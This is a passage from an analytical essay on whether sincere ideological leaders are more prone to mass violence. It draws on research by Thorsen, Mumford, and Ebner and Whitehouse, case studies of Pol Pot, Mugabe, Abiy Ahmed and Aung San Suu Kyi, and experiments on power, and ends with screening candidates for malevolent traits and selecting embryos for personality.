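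Including non-violent ideologues is a strength, because histories of atrocities leave them out. But the researchers deliberately chose both violent and non-violent leaders, so the study cannot show what share of ideological leaders become violent. The requirement that leaders be historically notable may also make ideology look more dangerous than it is, because an idealist who governs a small country peacefully is easier to forget than one who starts a war.

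Another problem is that the team built its scores from the same 80 leaders whose violence it then predicted. If researchers measure many characteristics in a fairly small group, some will separate the violent from the non-violent by coincidence. Testing the scores on other leaders would be more convincing.

A companion study of groups suggests that ideology is most dangerous when combined with other factors. *Violence in ideological and non-ideological groups* (Mumford, Bedell-Avers and colleagues, 2008) found that violent ideological groups had more extreme leaders, a stronger sense of their own righteousness and more indoctrination than the comparison groups, and operated amid more conflict and disruption. A leader can cultivate righteousness and indoctrination, but has less control over conflict and disruption in the country. The finding fits Staniland's view that ideology leads to killing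 when the situation gives leaders an incentive to escalate.

### Devotion to a group, threat and narcissism

Ebner and Whitehouse's theory about which devoted leaders turn violent begins with identity fusion, the merging of a person's identity with a group's. People who merely identify with a group follow its norms and think of themselves as typical members, and their individuality recedes while they do. Fused people keep a strong sense of self that includes the group.

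People can become fused with a group because they believe they share its ancestry, or because they have been through life-changing experiences with its members. Shared suffering creates especially strong fusion, which is why soldiers often call each other brothers. Many idealist leaders have spent years in prisons or guerrilla camps with their comrades, so fusion is probably common among them.

Studies have linked fusion to violence on behalf of the group among Libyan rebels, Brazilian football hooligans and farmers in Cameroon, mainly when people thought the group was in danger. But in a study of Islamist fundamentalists in Indonesia, ordinary identification with the group predicted extreme violence better than fusion did.

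Fusion with a group and a sense of danger may not be enough to produce violence. In *Is There a Language of Terrorists?*, Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2022) analysed fifteen manifestos as part of a project that compared terrorists with activists and extremists who had never turned violent. The terrorists tended to write as if they were fused with their group. They also demonised an enemy, described it as a grave threat to the group, and approved of violence in the group's defence. Ebner and Whitehouse call this combination a "deadly cocktail" because they think each element is harmless without the others.

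Mandela's conduct after Hani's murder fits this account. He had strong reason to feel both fusion and threat, but his broadcast made it harder for his followers to treat all white people as the enemy. He also seems to have regarded all of South Africa as his group. If so, the group a leader is fused with matters, as well as the strength of the fusion. A leader fused with a whole country may see an attack on any part of it as an attack on himself, and try to prevent it.

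The last part of the theory is narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance that often comes with a need for admiration. Research has linked it to aggression, particularly after an insult or humiliation. In a wargame experiment, more narcissistic players were more likely to attack.

Ebner and Whitehouse expect their Narcissist to kill mainly his own opponents and their Fanatic to commit mass violence. They expect the deadliest leaders to be both narcissistic and fanatical, and to commit genocide. They describe these types as positions that leaders move towards rather than categories that every leader must fit.

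### The pilot study and what has followed

In a first test, Ebner and Whitehouse analysed 700,000 words from twenty authoritarian leaders. The violent leaders included Hitler, Stalin, Pinochet and Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea. The leaders in the control group used little or no violence. Before the analysis, the researchers interviewed twenty experts on violent leaders and publicly registered their predictions, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results.

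The researchers searched the texts for language associated with fusion, threat, hatred, approval of violence and narcissism, and checked the results by hand and with AI. Ten people, five of whom did not know the predictions, tested the coding scheme. The researchers found statistically significant differences in language between leaders with different records of violence, which they describe as initial support for their theory. But they have not said how large the differences were or how often the method would misidentify a peaceful leader as dangerous.

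By July 2025, Ebner and Whitehouse were writing up the pilot and expanding the study to more than 120 leaders. Their 2026 conference presentation, *When Despots Become Deadly*, argued that the dominant explanations of mass violence overlook leaders' psychology. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published detailed results from either study.

Twenty leaders is a small sample for a theory with this many parts. The violent ones include some of the worst killers of the past 120 years, so they probably differ from the control group in many ways besides psychology, such as whether their countries were at war. A leader's language can be used to predict violence only if it comes before the violence begins, and a dictator who is already killing people has an obvious reason to describe them as a threat.

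In *Democidal Thinking* (2018), Saucier and Akers analysed texts from 20 cases of mass killing by governments and found 20 features that appeared in most of them. Prominent ones included a belief that the victims were inferior by nature, language that denied their humanity, and paranoid thinking. Certain kinds of nationalism were also common, but many peaceful politicians are nationalists, so nationalism alone is a poor warning sign. Together with Thorsen's results and the risk models of Harff and Hazlett, these findings fairly consistently support the view that exclusionary beliefs make a ruler more dangerous, while the evidence that sincerity alone does so is much weaker.

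### Different comparisons, different idealists

Thorsen and Mumford's team disagree partly because they compared different groups of leaders. Thorsen compared idealist dictators with selfish dictators, many of whom tortured and killed to stay in office. Mumford's team chose from a broader range of notable leaders. An idealist can be less violent than a selfish dictator like Mobutu but more violent than an ordinary pragmatic politician.

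These researchers also had different kinds of people in mind. Many of Thorsen's idealists were patriots or modernisers with fairly moderate aims. In Mumford's wider work on leadership, an ideological leader rallies followers around strongly held values and, often, an idealised past. Ebner and Whitehouse's Fanatic is a narrower type who is sincere but also hates another group and approves of violence. Thorsen, too, expected a similar type, the exclusionary idealist, to be the most violent, so the two theories are closer than their main results suggest.

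Leaders with mixed motives make the comparison harder. Thorsen put selfishness and idealism at opposite ends of one scale, whereas Ebner and Whitehouse think a leader can be both very selfish and very idealistic. A dictator equally obsessed with his own greatness and devoted to his nation could fall in the middle of Thorsen's scale, but Ebner and Whitehouse would expect him to be among the deadliest. Leaving such leaders out of the most idealistic category would make idealists look safer than they are.

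The studies also differ in how they measure violence. Ebner and Whitehouse are trying to explain massacres, whereas Thorsen averaged repression over many years of rule, and most years under a dictator involve no massacre.

### Averages and extremes

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose there are 100 selfish dictators and 100 idealists, each scored for repression from 0 (least) to 10 (most). Ninety of the selfish dictators score 5 and kill 100 people each, and the other ten score 8 and kill 10,000 each. Among the idealists, 95 score 4 and kill 100 people each, and the other five score 10 and kill a million each.

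| Invented figures | 100 selfish dictators | 100 idealists |
|---|---|---|
| Average repression score | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Rulers who commit mass violence | 10 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 109,000 | 5,009,500 |

The idealists are less repressive on average and only half as likely to commit mass violence, but they cause 98% of the deaths, and the five deadliest rulers are all idealists. The expected number of deaths under a randomly chosen idealist is 46 times as high as under a randomly chosen dictator from the other group. A researcher who compared only average repression scores would miss this and conclude that idealism makes dictators safer.

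The real figures are unknown, but Thorsen's method would have trouble detecting a pattern like this. Cambodia under Pol Pot averaged −2.4 on Fariss's scale, and few countries have scored worse. Since the scale stops at about −3, a regime that kills a hundred times as many people as another cannot score a hundred times worse. Each country-year also counts equally. Pol Pot ruled for less than four years, so his rule could account for at most five of the 2,481 country-years.

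Her allowance for earlier repression also works poorly for rulers who start killing at once, because it treats the level of repression in the year a dictator took power as inherited. Pol Pot's forces took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and drove its people into the countryside within days. Much of that year's violence was his own, but the method would count it as part of the starting point.

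Thorsen checked whether the most idealistic dictators were as repressive as the most selfish ones, with milder rulers in between, and found no sign of it. This check also compared averages, so it could easily miss a few extreme cases. Only about 70 of her dictators were in the most idealistic category. If 2% of such rulers were willing to kill on Pol Pot's scale, a sample of 70 would have about a one in four chance of including none.

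The worst cases could plausibly be idealists. A selfish dictator usually has little to gain from further killing once he feels secure, and he needs people to tax. An idealist who wants to eliminate a group has a reason to keep killing until it is gone, even if this endangers his rule. But a selfish dictator who never feels secure may not stop either. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea, whom most accounts describe as paranoid, killed tens of thousands of people in the 1970s in a country of about 300,000.

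### Pol Pot as an idealist

In her case studies, Thorsen concluded that Pol Pot, like Nyerere and Lee, was almost certainly an idealist. She started with a 30% probability that each man was sincere and raised it above 95% as she found behaviour that a selfish ruler would be unlikely to show. Rulers who score this high for sincerity can still differ greatly in how many people they kill. Nyerere's rule involved no campaign of killing, while Pol Pot's regime killed about a fifth of Cambodia's eight million people.

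The case for Pol Pot's sincerity is partly circular. Thorsen counted his extreme violence as evidence that he believed in his ideology, then described the violence as a result of that ideology, a problem she acknowledges. The same problem affects the finding by Althaus and colleagues that fanatics caused 69% of deaths from mass violence. Their definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use any means, so mass killing may itself help qualify a ruler as a fanatic, which would make the finding less surprising.

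Some evidence about Pol Pot avoids this circularity. He built his movement among poor peasants, although city dwellers would have been easier to organise. He does not seem to have lived in luxury or used his position to get rich. After Vietnam drove him from power in 1979, he kept fighting and teaching his ideas from the Thai border for more than a decade. Even some people who had known him in his youth and later lost relatives under his regime denied that he was selfish.

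His persecution of ethnic Vietnamese also made no sense as a way to stay in power, since it provoked Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour whose army overthrew him. Thorsen mentions reports that he was paranoid but doubts that paranoia alone explains his actions, because he had shown signs of it since the 1960s and still chose to keep fighting for the revolution when he could have fled abroad.

Someone who believes in an exclusionary ideology can keep finding new people to exclude, as Pol Pot did. He treated rural members of the country's main ethnic group, the Khmers, as the true Cambodians, and city dwellers and the Vietnamese as enemies. About 40% of the urban population died. But his regime also killed many rural Khmers for small offences or supposed disloyalty, as well as members of its own party.

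People who met Pol Pot when he was young would have had trouble predicting his later violence. After studying in France, he told his brother that he had entered politics because he cared about the people. According to Thorsen, he already held nationalist beliefs, but his ideology became more exclusionary after he took over the Cambodian communist movement in 1963, twelve years before he came to power.

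## Leaders who abandoned restraint

Pol Pot's government began killing as soon as it took power. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Abiy Ahmed of Ethiopia first won praise for their restraint, but each presided over mass killing within three years of taking office. Aung San Suu Kyi of Myanmar, once among the world's most admired dissidents, defended her country at the International Court of Justice after its army had driven out most of the Rohingya minority.

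Power may have changed these leaders, or they may always have been willing to use or excuse mass violence, and this became clear only when they faced a serious threat. Their early restraint may also have been a tactic that they dropped when it stopped being useful.

If power corrupted a leader, he would probably have been milder at first, in private as well as in public, and become harsher as his power grew, even without a new threat. If a threat revealed that he had always been willing to use violence, the violence would probably have begun soon after the threat appeared and eased when it passed. If his restraint was a tactic, he would probably have prepared for violence while preaching peace, and been considerate mainly towards people whose goodwill he needed. Private papers would be the best evidence, but historians seldom see them while the leader or his party is still in power.

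### Mugabe's offer of reconciliation

Mugabe led ZANU and Joshua Nkomo led ZAPU, the two movements that had fought white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. By the 1970s ZANU recruited mainly from Shona speakers in the east and ZAPU from Ndebele speakers in the west, a region called Matabeleland. In 1980 ZANU won 57 of the 100 seats in parliament.

On the eve of independence, Mugabe declared that the wrongs of the past "must now stand forgiven and forgotten" (*Speech on the day of Zimbabwe's Independence*, 1980). He warned that majority rule could become inhuman if the majority persecuted people who looked or thought differently. He gave cabinet posts to white politicians and Nkomo. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who knew Mugabe, writes in a review for Daily Maverick that this was in many respects a greater reconciliation than the one in South Africa after Mandela's release.

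Mugabe offered reconciliation more clearly to white people than to ZAPU. Rwodzi's *Reconciliation* (2020) argues that Mugabe defined reconciliation narrowly, as mending relations with the former white rulers, and left out his black rivals. It also asks whether he had much choice, since the agreement that ended the war protected white property and reserved 20 seats in parliament for white people.

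In October 1980, six months after the speech, Mugabe signed an agreement with North Korea to train a special brigade. There was very little civil unrest at the time, according to *Breaking the Silence, Building True Peace* (1999), the Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace's summary of a report that drew on testimony from more than a thousand people. The Fifth Brigade used different radios and codes from the rest of the army and answered only to Mugabe. He named it Gukurahundi, after the rain that washes away the chaff before spring.

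### The killings in Matabeleland

The government soon faced real threats. Former guerrillas from the two movements fought each other near Bulawayo, the main city of Matabeleland, and more than 300 people died in one battle in February 1981. South African agents blew up ZANU's headquarters that December. They also planted some of the hidden weapons that the government later used as evidence against ZAPU. In February 1982 Mugabe expelled ZAPU's leaders from the cabinet over these weapons. Many former ZAPU fighters then deserted from the army, and some of them robbed and killed civilians.

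The Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace found that these dissidents never numbered more than 400, and two treason trials failed to prove that ZAPU's leaders were directing them. But in January 1983 the government sent the Fifth Brigade into northern Matabeleland. Within weeks its soldiers had murdered more than 2,000 civilians, many of them in public executions. In 1984, during a drought, the government also cut off food to southern Matabeleland, where 400,000 civilians lived, to starve out the dissidents there, who numbered no more than 200.

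Nobody knows the full death toll. *Wilful blindness*, a University of St Andrews article about Hazel Cameron's research, puts it between 10,000 and 20,000, with 3,000 to 5,000 killed in the first six weeks. Campbell's *The Matabeleland Massacre and Contemporary Zimbabwe* cites an estimate of about 20,000 from an association of genocide scholars. In *New documents allege Mugabe's complicity in 1980s massacres*, the historian Doran says Nkomo first suggested that figure while the killing was still going on. Doran thinks it may be too low because nobody has investigated large parts of the region. The Catholic commission recorded 1,437 deaths and 354 disappearances in just the two areas it studied closely, and even this partial count is well above the threshold for mass violence.

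Mugabe bears most of the responsibility. In April 1983 he said of troops in areas suspected of feeding dissidents, "We don't differentiate when we fight." According to Doran, Sydney Sekeramayi, a minister who helped oversee the operation, told a ZAPU colleague that the brigade was acting on Mugabe's explicit orders. The colleague told Australian diplomats, so the claim is second-hand. *Gukurahundi and Zimbabwe's Place in the 1980s Cold War* (Scarnecchia, 2023) reports that the American ambassador at the time guessed that Mugabe had approved an attack on dissidents without fully understanding how the brigade would treat civilians. But by March 1983 Catholic bishops had shown Mugabe evidence of the killings. He told a British general that using the brigade had been "a humanitarian action", and he let it return to Matabeleland that August.

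### Was Mugabe's restraint a tactic?

The view that power changed Mugabe does not explain Matabeleland well, because he arranged to create the brigade after only six months in power. One supporter of that view, a Zimbabwean quoted in African Business' *Mugabe’s Legacy by David B Moore* (2022), thought that Mugabe, surrounded by flatterers, came to believe in his own legend as a liberator. That may explain why he stayed in office until 2017.

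There had also been warning signs before independence. *How much longer the night?*, a review of books about Mugabe, says he played a prominent part in organising attacks on ZAPU by ZANU's youth groups after the two movements split in 1963. In 1977 he described the future Zimbabwe as a naturally Shona nation. Owen at first admired Mugabe's seriousness and apparent honesty, but by mid-1978 he had concluded that Mugabe wanted to "re-educate" his people through a one-party state. After independence, Mugabe was so conciliatory that Owen was embarrassed, thinking he had misjudged him, and did not return to his earlier view until 1982.

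Mugabe's restraint toward white people was most likely a tactic. He needed white farmers, Western aid and British military trainers, but he wanted to eliminate ZAPU as a rival. The Fifth Brigade treated white people in Matabeleland politely while killing their black neighbours, and a British officer took this as a sign that the soldiers were following orders. Mugabe tolerated white farmers until 2000, when voters rejected his draft constitution and his government backed the seizure of white-owned land. The killing of ZAPU supporters largely ended after Nkomo agreed in December 1987 to merge his party into ZANU.

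The threats probably affected the timing and scale of the violence. Without the desertions and the South African sabotage, Mugabe might have absorbed ZAPU through bribery and arrests. But he did not need to starve a province to fight a few hundred armed men.

Another explanation from economists is that a ruler can become a tyrant without planning to. In *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, Larcom, Sarr and Willems model a dictator who does not know how much wrongdoing he can get away with, so he experiments. Past crimes make further repression more worthwhile to him, for example because he would face punishment if he lost power. He can end up trapped in a level of repression that he regrets, and would have been better off if someone had held him to account earlier. Their examples include Mugabe, who got worse, and Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who improved.

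Some of what happened in Zimbabwe fits the model. In early 1983 British and American officials agreed to avoid public criticism of the killings, so Mugabe learned that he could get away with a great deal. His government reduced the violence after news of it leaked and diplomats began asking questions, which suggests stronger protests might have achieved more. But the model shows only that a leader can slide into tyranny by accident, and Doran thinks the evidence shows a sustained plan to remove all opposition within five years of independence.

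### Abiy Ahmed and the war in Tigray

Abiy Ahmed became prime minister of Ethiopia in April 2018. He freed thousands of political prisoners, invited exiled opponents home and made peace with Eritrea, which had fought Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000. He promoted a philosophy called *medemer*, Amharic for "coming together". When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in December 2019, he recalled serving in the war with Eritrea as a young soldier and called war "the epitome of hell for all involved".

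Less than a year later he was at war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had dominated Ethiopia's government for 27 years and still ran the northern region of Tigray. The party refused to join Abiy's new national party, and in September 2020 it held a regional election that his government had declared illegal. On the night of 3 November its forces attacked federal army bases in Tigray, and Abiy ordered an offensive. Eritrean troops and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on his side.

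Estimates of the death toll over the next two years range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Most of the civilian deaths were probably from hunger or lack of medical care, after the government cut off banking, electricity and communications and let in little aid. In 2022 a United Nations commission found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had used starvation as a method of warfare, which the government denied. Soldiers also massacred civilians. The number they killed directly is uncertain but probably well over 1,000. Eritrean troops carried out some of the worst massacres, including one of several hundred people in the town of Axum. Tigrayan forces killed civilians too, mainly in Amhara and Afar.

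Abiy commanded the army that began the offensive, and his government could have restored services to Tigray and let food through. In late November 2020 he told parliament that his soldiers had not killed a single civilian while taking Tigray's towns, and for months he denied that Eritrean troops were there. He did not control those troops, but they could not have stayed for long without his consent.

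The warning signs about Abiy were weaker than those about Mugabe. Abiy had helped run Ethiopia's electronic surveillance agency. In 2018 he spoke of "daytime hyenas", a phrase many Ethiopians took to mean the TPLF. In May 2020 Amnesty International reported killings and torture by his security forces in the Oromia and Amhara regions. But most new leaders of a country with armed rebels and a history of repression would have had similar records.

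The TPLF's attack makes it more plausible that circumstances revealed Abiy's willingness to fight. Almost any government would have responded with force, although not necessarily by cutting off food. The New York Times reported in December 2021 that Abiy had been planning a campaign against the TPLF with Eritrea's president for months before the attack. If so, the peace with Eritrea may have become, or always have been, an alliance against a shared enemy. But the two leaders may have planned for a war without intending to start one, and they have not released records of what they agreed. Abiy signed a peace agreement in November 2022, when his side was winning, which suggests that he did not mean to destroy the Tigrayans as a people.

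### Aung San Suu Kyi and the Rohingya

Aung San Suu Kyi spent about 15 years under house arrest for opposing Myanmar's military rulers and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1991. In an essay published that year, she wrote, "It is not power that corrupts but fear." She meant that fear corrupts both rulers, who are afraid of losing power, and their subjects, who are afraid of those who have it.

Her party won the 2015 election, and she became head of the civilian government in 2016. But the constitution let the army choose its own commander, run the police and border forces, and block any constitutional amendment. In August 2017, militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority to whom Myanmar has largely denied citizenship, attacked about 30 police posts in the western state of Rakhine. The army responded by burning villages, killing and raping their residents, and driving more than 700,000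 people into Bangladesh.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed refugees and estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month. A United Nations mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and another survey of refugees gave a figure of about 24,000. Myanmar's authorities acknowledged only about 400 deaths and called most of the dead militants.

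Aung San Suu Kyi did not order the killings and could not have dismissed the generals who did. She lacked the means for mass violence, so it is impossible to tell from her case what she would have done with an army. But she could have spoken out, and she instead helped defend the army. In September 2017 she blamed "a huge iceberg of misinformation" for distorting the crisis. In December 2019 she answered a charge of genocide brought by The Gambia at the International Court of Justice. She conceded that soldiers might have used disproportionate force in some cases, but called The Gambia's account incomplete and misleading.

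She also defended the prosecution of two Reuters journalists who had uncovered the murder of ten Rohingya men. They were in custody for more than 500 days, longer than the soldiers convicted of the murders were. The president, a close ally of hers, had the power to pardon them and eventually did.

Power probably did not change Aung San Suu Kyi much, because her attitude toward the Rohingya was visible before she had any. After violence in Rakhine in 2012 displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, she avoided condemning the persecution and told the BBC in 2013 that there was fear on both sides. Her party fielded no Muslim candidates in the 2015 election. She had seldom said anything specific about the Rohingya, though foreign admirers had assumed that someone who suffered for democracy would defend every minority.

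Her silence may have been tactical, since she needed Buddhist voters and hoped to persuade the army to give up more power. Or she may have shared the common view in Myanmar that the Rohingya did not belong there. In June 2021, a few months after the army overthrew and imprisoned her, an opposition government that included many of her party colleagues promised the Rohingya citizenship rights. This suggests that the need to live with the army and its supporters had influenced her party's position, but it isn't evidence of her own beliefs, because she was in detention and had no part in the promise.

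### Experiments on power

The effect of power is hard to isolate in historical cases because nobody can observe the same leader without it, but experimenters can assign power at random. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis reported an experiment in which about thirty students each managed four workers in a simulated company. The managers could not see the workers, whose output Kipnis had scripted. Half the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the others could rely only on their title and persuasion.

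The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often. They also thought less of the workers' performance, credited the results to their own control and were less interested in meeting the workers. Kipnis concluded that power encourages people to treat others as objects to manipulate. But the experiment measured attitudes and management style, and gave the managers no chance to do anyone serious harm.

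Katherine DeCelles and colleagues argued in 2012 that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, or how important being fair, caring and honest is to their self-image. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. Some students wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

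Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. Power therefore seemed to strengthen the tendencies people already had, a finding that would help people choose trustworthy leaders. But the differences were small, and 102 people are too few to measure such an effect precisely.

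In a larger 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders decided how to pay themselves and their followers with real money, and could increase their own earnings by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240, people who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them over time. A short test of character before someone takes office could miss this decline.

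Later work has cast doubt on parts of this research. A well-known experiment with 42 people had found that standing in expansive "power poses" changed their hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, the participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change. In 2018 Michael Schaerer and colleagues pointed out that many studies of power compare powerful people with powerless ones, without a neutral group. In their experiments, people with little power treated others as objects just as much as people with a lot of power did. Unequal relationships may therefore cause some of the effects that researchers have attributed to having power.

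Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis covered more than 100 experiments with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other cannot refuse. The "dictators" gave away about 28% on average. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave it all away. The experiments show how much people differ from one another in their behavior when the other person cannot stop them, but not whether power changes people.

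### From a laboratory to a state

These experiments cannot show how many people would order a massacre, because the worst outcome in them is an unfair payment. A participant has power over a few strangers and a small amount of money for an hour or so. A ruler may have power for decades, surrounded by people who depend on his favour and hide bad news from him. He may also fear prison or death if he loses, as Mugabe and Abiy had some reason to, and no ethics board would let psychologists create that fear in an experiment.

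Participants also know that a researcher is watching, so their power is never fully unchecked. Researchers assign power at random, whereas rulers have usually fought for their positions. Random assignment lets an experiment separate the effect of power from the traits of people who seek it, but people who become rulers may react to power differently from students.

Studies that followed real leaders over time would be more relevant. Owen, who is also a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that some heads of government acquire a "hubris syndrome" of overconfidence and contempt for advice, which usually fades after they leave office. They relied on biographies and public conduct and did not examine the leaders, so the syndrome is a hypothesis, not an established diagnosis. It also describes recklessness better than it describes a willingness to kill.

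### Motives that seldom seem to change

Thorsen's study of 297 dictators gives some evidence against the view that power usually changes people. The motives of only 5% of them, about 15 rulers, seemed to change over time. If idealists regularly became selfish after years in power, the figure should be much higher.

But it is probably too low, because an obituary has to fit a whole life into 500 to 3,000 words. Its writer knows how the ruler turned out and may describe his early ideals as a pretence, or his later greed as something he had always had. A gradual change is especially easy to miss because it has no specific date. Thorsen's scale also had only four steps, and she scored rulers whose motives changed by the motive that dominated their time in office.

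Even if the figure is right, it concerns what rulers wanted, not what they were willing to do to get it. Mugabe favoured a one-party state before independence and was still pursuing one in 1987. An obituary could accurately call his aims constant, although in those years he went from giving Nkomo a cabinet seat to killing thousands of Nkomo's supporters.

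## Could restraint be selected for?

If Mugabe was willing to crush his rivals long before he took office, a careful observer might have noticed and kept him away from power. Plans to enhance only trustworthy people depend on someone judging this reliably, which is a very different task for adults than for embryos.

An adult who volunteers for a brain implant has decades of past behaviour that selectors can examine before deciding whether to allow the enhancement. An embryo has done nothing yet, so selectors can look only at its DNA and its parents. The child's character shows only after the enhancement. Society could still decide how much power to give the grown child, but it could not remove the added intelligence.

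### What an adult's past reveals

Thorsen found that dictators who had been guerrillas or prisoners, and those who were well educated, were more often idealists. One likely reason is that these people gave up more. Someone who only wants to be rich would do better to join the army or the ruling party than to fight or go to prison for a cause that will probably lose. An educated person can usually earn a good living without the risks of politics.

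This filter removes some selfish people, but it lets through idealists who are willing to kill. Mugabe spent about ten years in detention, earned several university degrees and led a guerrilla movement, so he had all three of Thorsen's markers before he sent the Fifth Brigade into Matabeleland. Pol Pot had studied in Paris and fought as a guerrilla.

A guerrilla war may even favour killers, because a commander who cannot order an ambush is unlikely to rise. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make a similar point about unstable dictatorships, where anyone reluctant to murder or betray people is at a disadvantage. They note that a lottery or a hereditary monarchy would at least produce rulers no more malevolent than the general population.

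How candidates have treated people who could not retaliate is probably better evidence of restraint than what they suffered for a cause. But most candidates for enhancement would be scientists or engineers, who have had power only over students and employees, and whose superiors could step in.

Some police forces test their officers by staging a chance to steal, for example by having an undercover colleague hand in a wallet full of cash. This works only if the officer does not suspect a test, and nobody could convincingly stage unchecked power over a country. Ambitious candidates would also take up whatever the selectors rewarded, such as charity work or modest living.

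### Screening for malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann propose testing personality directly, focusing on the Dark Tetrad, which is narcissism and three traits that overlap with it. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree, so the screening would look for very high levels.

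Althaus and Baumann would like to screen for malevolent traits in heads of government, company leaders and the first people whose brains are emulated. The first emulations could greatly influence later ones, so keeping malevolent people out of that group might do a lot of good. But Althaus and Baumann warn that competition between emulations could bring the traits back.

They cite Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, as evidence that personality matters. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, which would bias such comparisons. They think dangerous ideologies have probably affected history more than leaders' personalities have. They still argue for working on personality, partly because far fewer people do so and partly because malevolent people tend to be drawn to violent ideologies.

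The main practical difficulty is that most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can lie. The people most important to identify are the least likely to have a diagnosis or a criminal record. A standard checklist for psychopathy gives points for impulsiveness, which is more likely to lead to prison than to high office. Althaus and Baumann think a cruel and manipulative person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than one who is also impulsive.

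Asking former colleagues would help, but a manipulative candidate may have charmed or frightened them. Experienced politicians misjudge people too. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. He may have said this for diplomatic reasons.

Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to cheat, perhaps using brain scans. There is some basis for this. In 1993 Christopher Patrick and colleagues reported that most prisoners in their study startled more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at unpleasant pictures, but highly psychopathic prisoners did not. But researchers usually develop such tests on convicted or diagnosed people, who may differ from the self-controlled kind that reaches high office.

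In later work, Eunike Wetzel and colleagues tested questionnaires that make people choose between equally flattering descriptions of themselves, and found that this format reduced faking but did not prevent it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that better tests could allow countries to make "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office. No country seems to have tried this, and nobody appears to have produced a test that would justify it.

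Althaus and Baumann compare screening to the background checks that governments carry out before giving officials access to secrets. People accept these intrusive checks because so much is at stake, but the checks can fail. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Even a perfect test of malevolence would miss some dangerous people. Someone who is kind to friends and feels guilt easily could still believe that an entire class or ethnic group threatens the nation. Selectors would also have to assess beliefs, perhaps using the language markers that Ebner and Whitehouse are studying, but candidates can hide their beliefs more easily than their temperament.

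### How much a fairly good test would help

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidates would abuse unchecked power, and that a test gives the right answer 80% of the time for both dangerous and safe people. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous and 20 of them pass. The other 900 are safe and 720 of them pass. The test therefore reduces the share of dangerous people from 10% of all candidates to 2.7% of those who pass (20 of 740).

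The test reduces the chance that a person who passes is dangerous by almost three-quarters. But if a programme enhances 100 people who passed, and their chances of being dangerous are independent, the probability that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. A second test of the same quality would reduce the share of dangerous people among those who pass both to about 0.7%, if its errors were independent of the first test's.

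| Invented figures: chance that at least one person is dangerous | No test | One test | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people enhanced | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| 20 people enhanced | 88% | 42% | 13% |
| 100 people enhanced | over 99.9% | 94% | 50% |

Screening therefore helps much more in a small programme than in a large one. A single test would have to be right about 99.5% of the time to bring the risk for 100 people down to about 5%, and no personality test is close to that accurate.

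The second test would probably help less than the table suggests, because someone who can fool one examiner can often fool another. The starting figure of 10% may also be too low for volunteers. If great power attracted ambitious people and 20% of applicants were dangerous, about 6% of those who passed one test would be dangerous.

The test also rejects 180 safe candidates in the first example, more than twice the number of dangerous people it catches. That might be acceptable when filling a few very powerful jobs, but denying people a medical treatment because of such a test would be hard to defend.

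These risks matter most if a dangerous person could act before the others noticed.

### Choosing among embryos

During fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos by their genetic risk of disease, and some offer predictions of intelligence. These tests use polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents could in principle use a score for kindness in the same way.

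Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Agreeableness, which covers compassion, respect for others and trust, is the closest of these to kindness. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for 30–60% of the variation in personality. But *Personality Genomics*, a review of DNA studies by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), reports that common genetic variants account for only about 5–15% of it, typically around 10%.

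Part of the gap is probably due to rare variants and to genes whose effects depend on one another. Short questionnaires also measure personality badly, which makes the genetic influence look smaller than it is. The twin figures may also be too high. In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, Michel Nivard said that twins tend to rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics.

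Larger studies have found many more of the variants involved. In 2024 *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* reported the first three places in the genome reliably linked to agreeableness, compared with 208 for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. A study published in *Nature* in September 2026 linked more than 1,200 genes to the Big Five, using data from about 600,000 people for most of the traits and over 1.1 million for neuroticism. According to Live Science, the study confirmed the low estimates from earlier DNA studies. Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) says the results do not suggest that DNA can directly predict personality.

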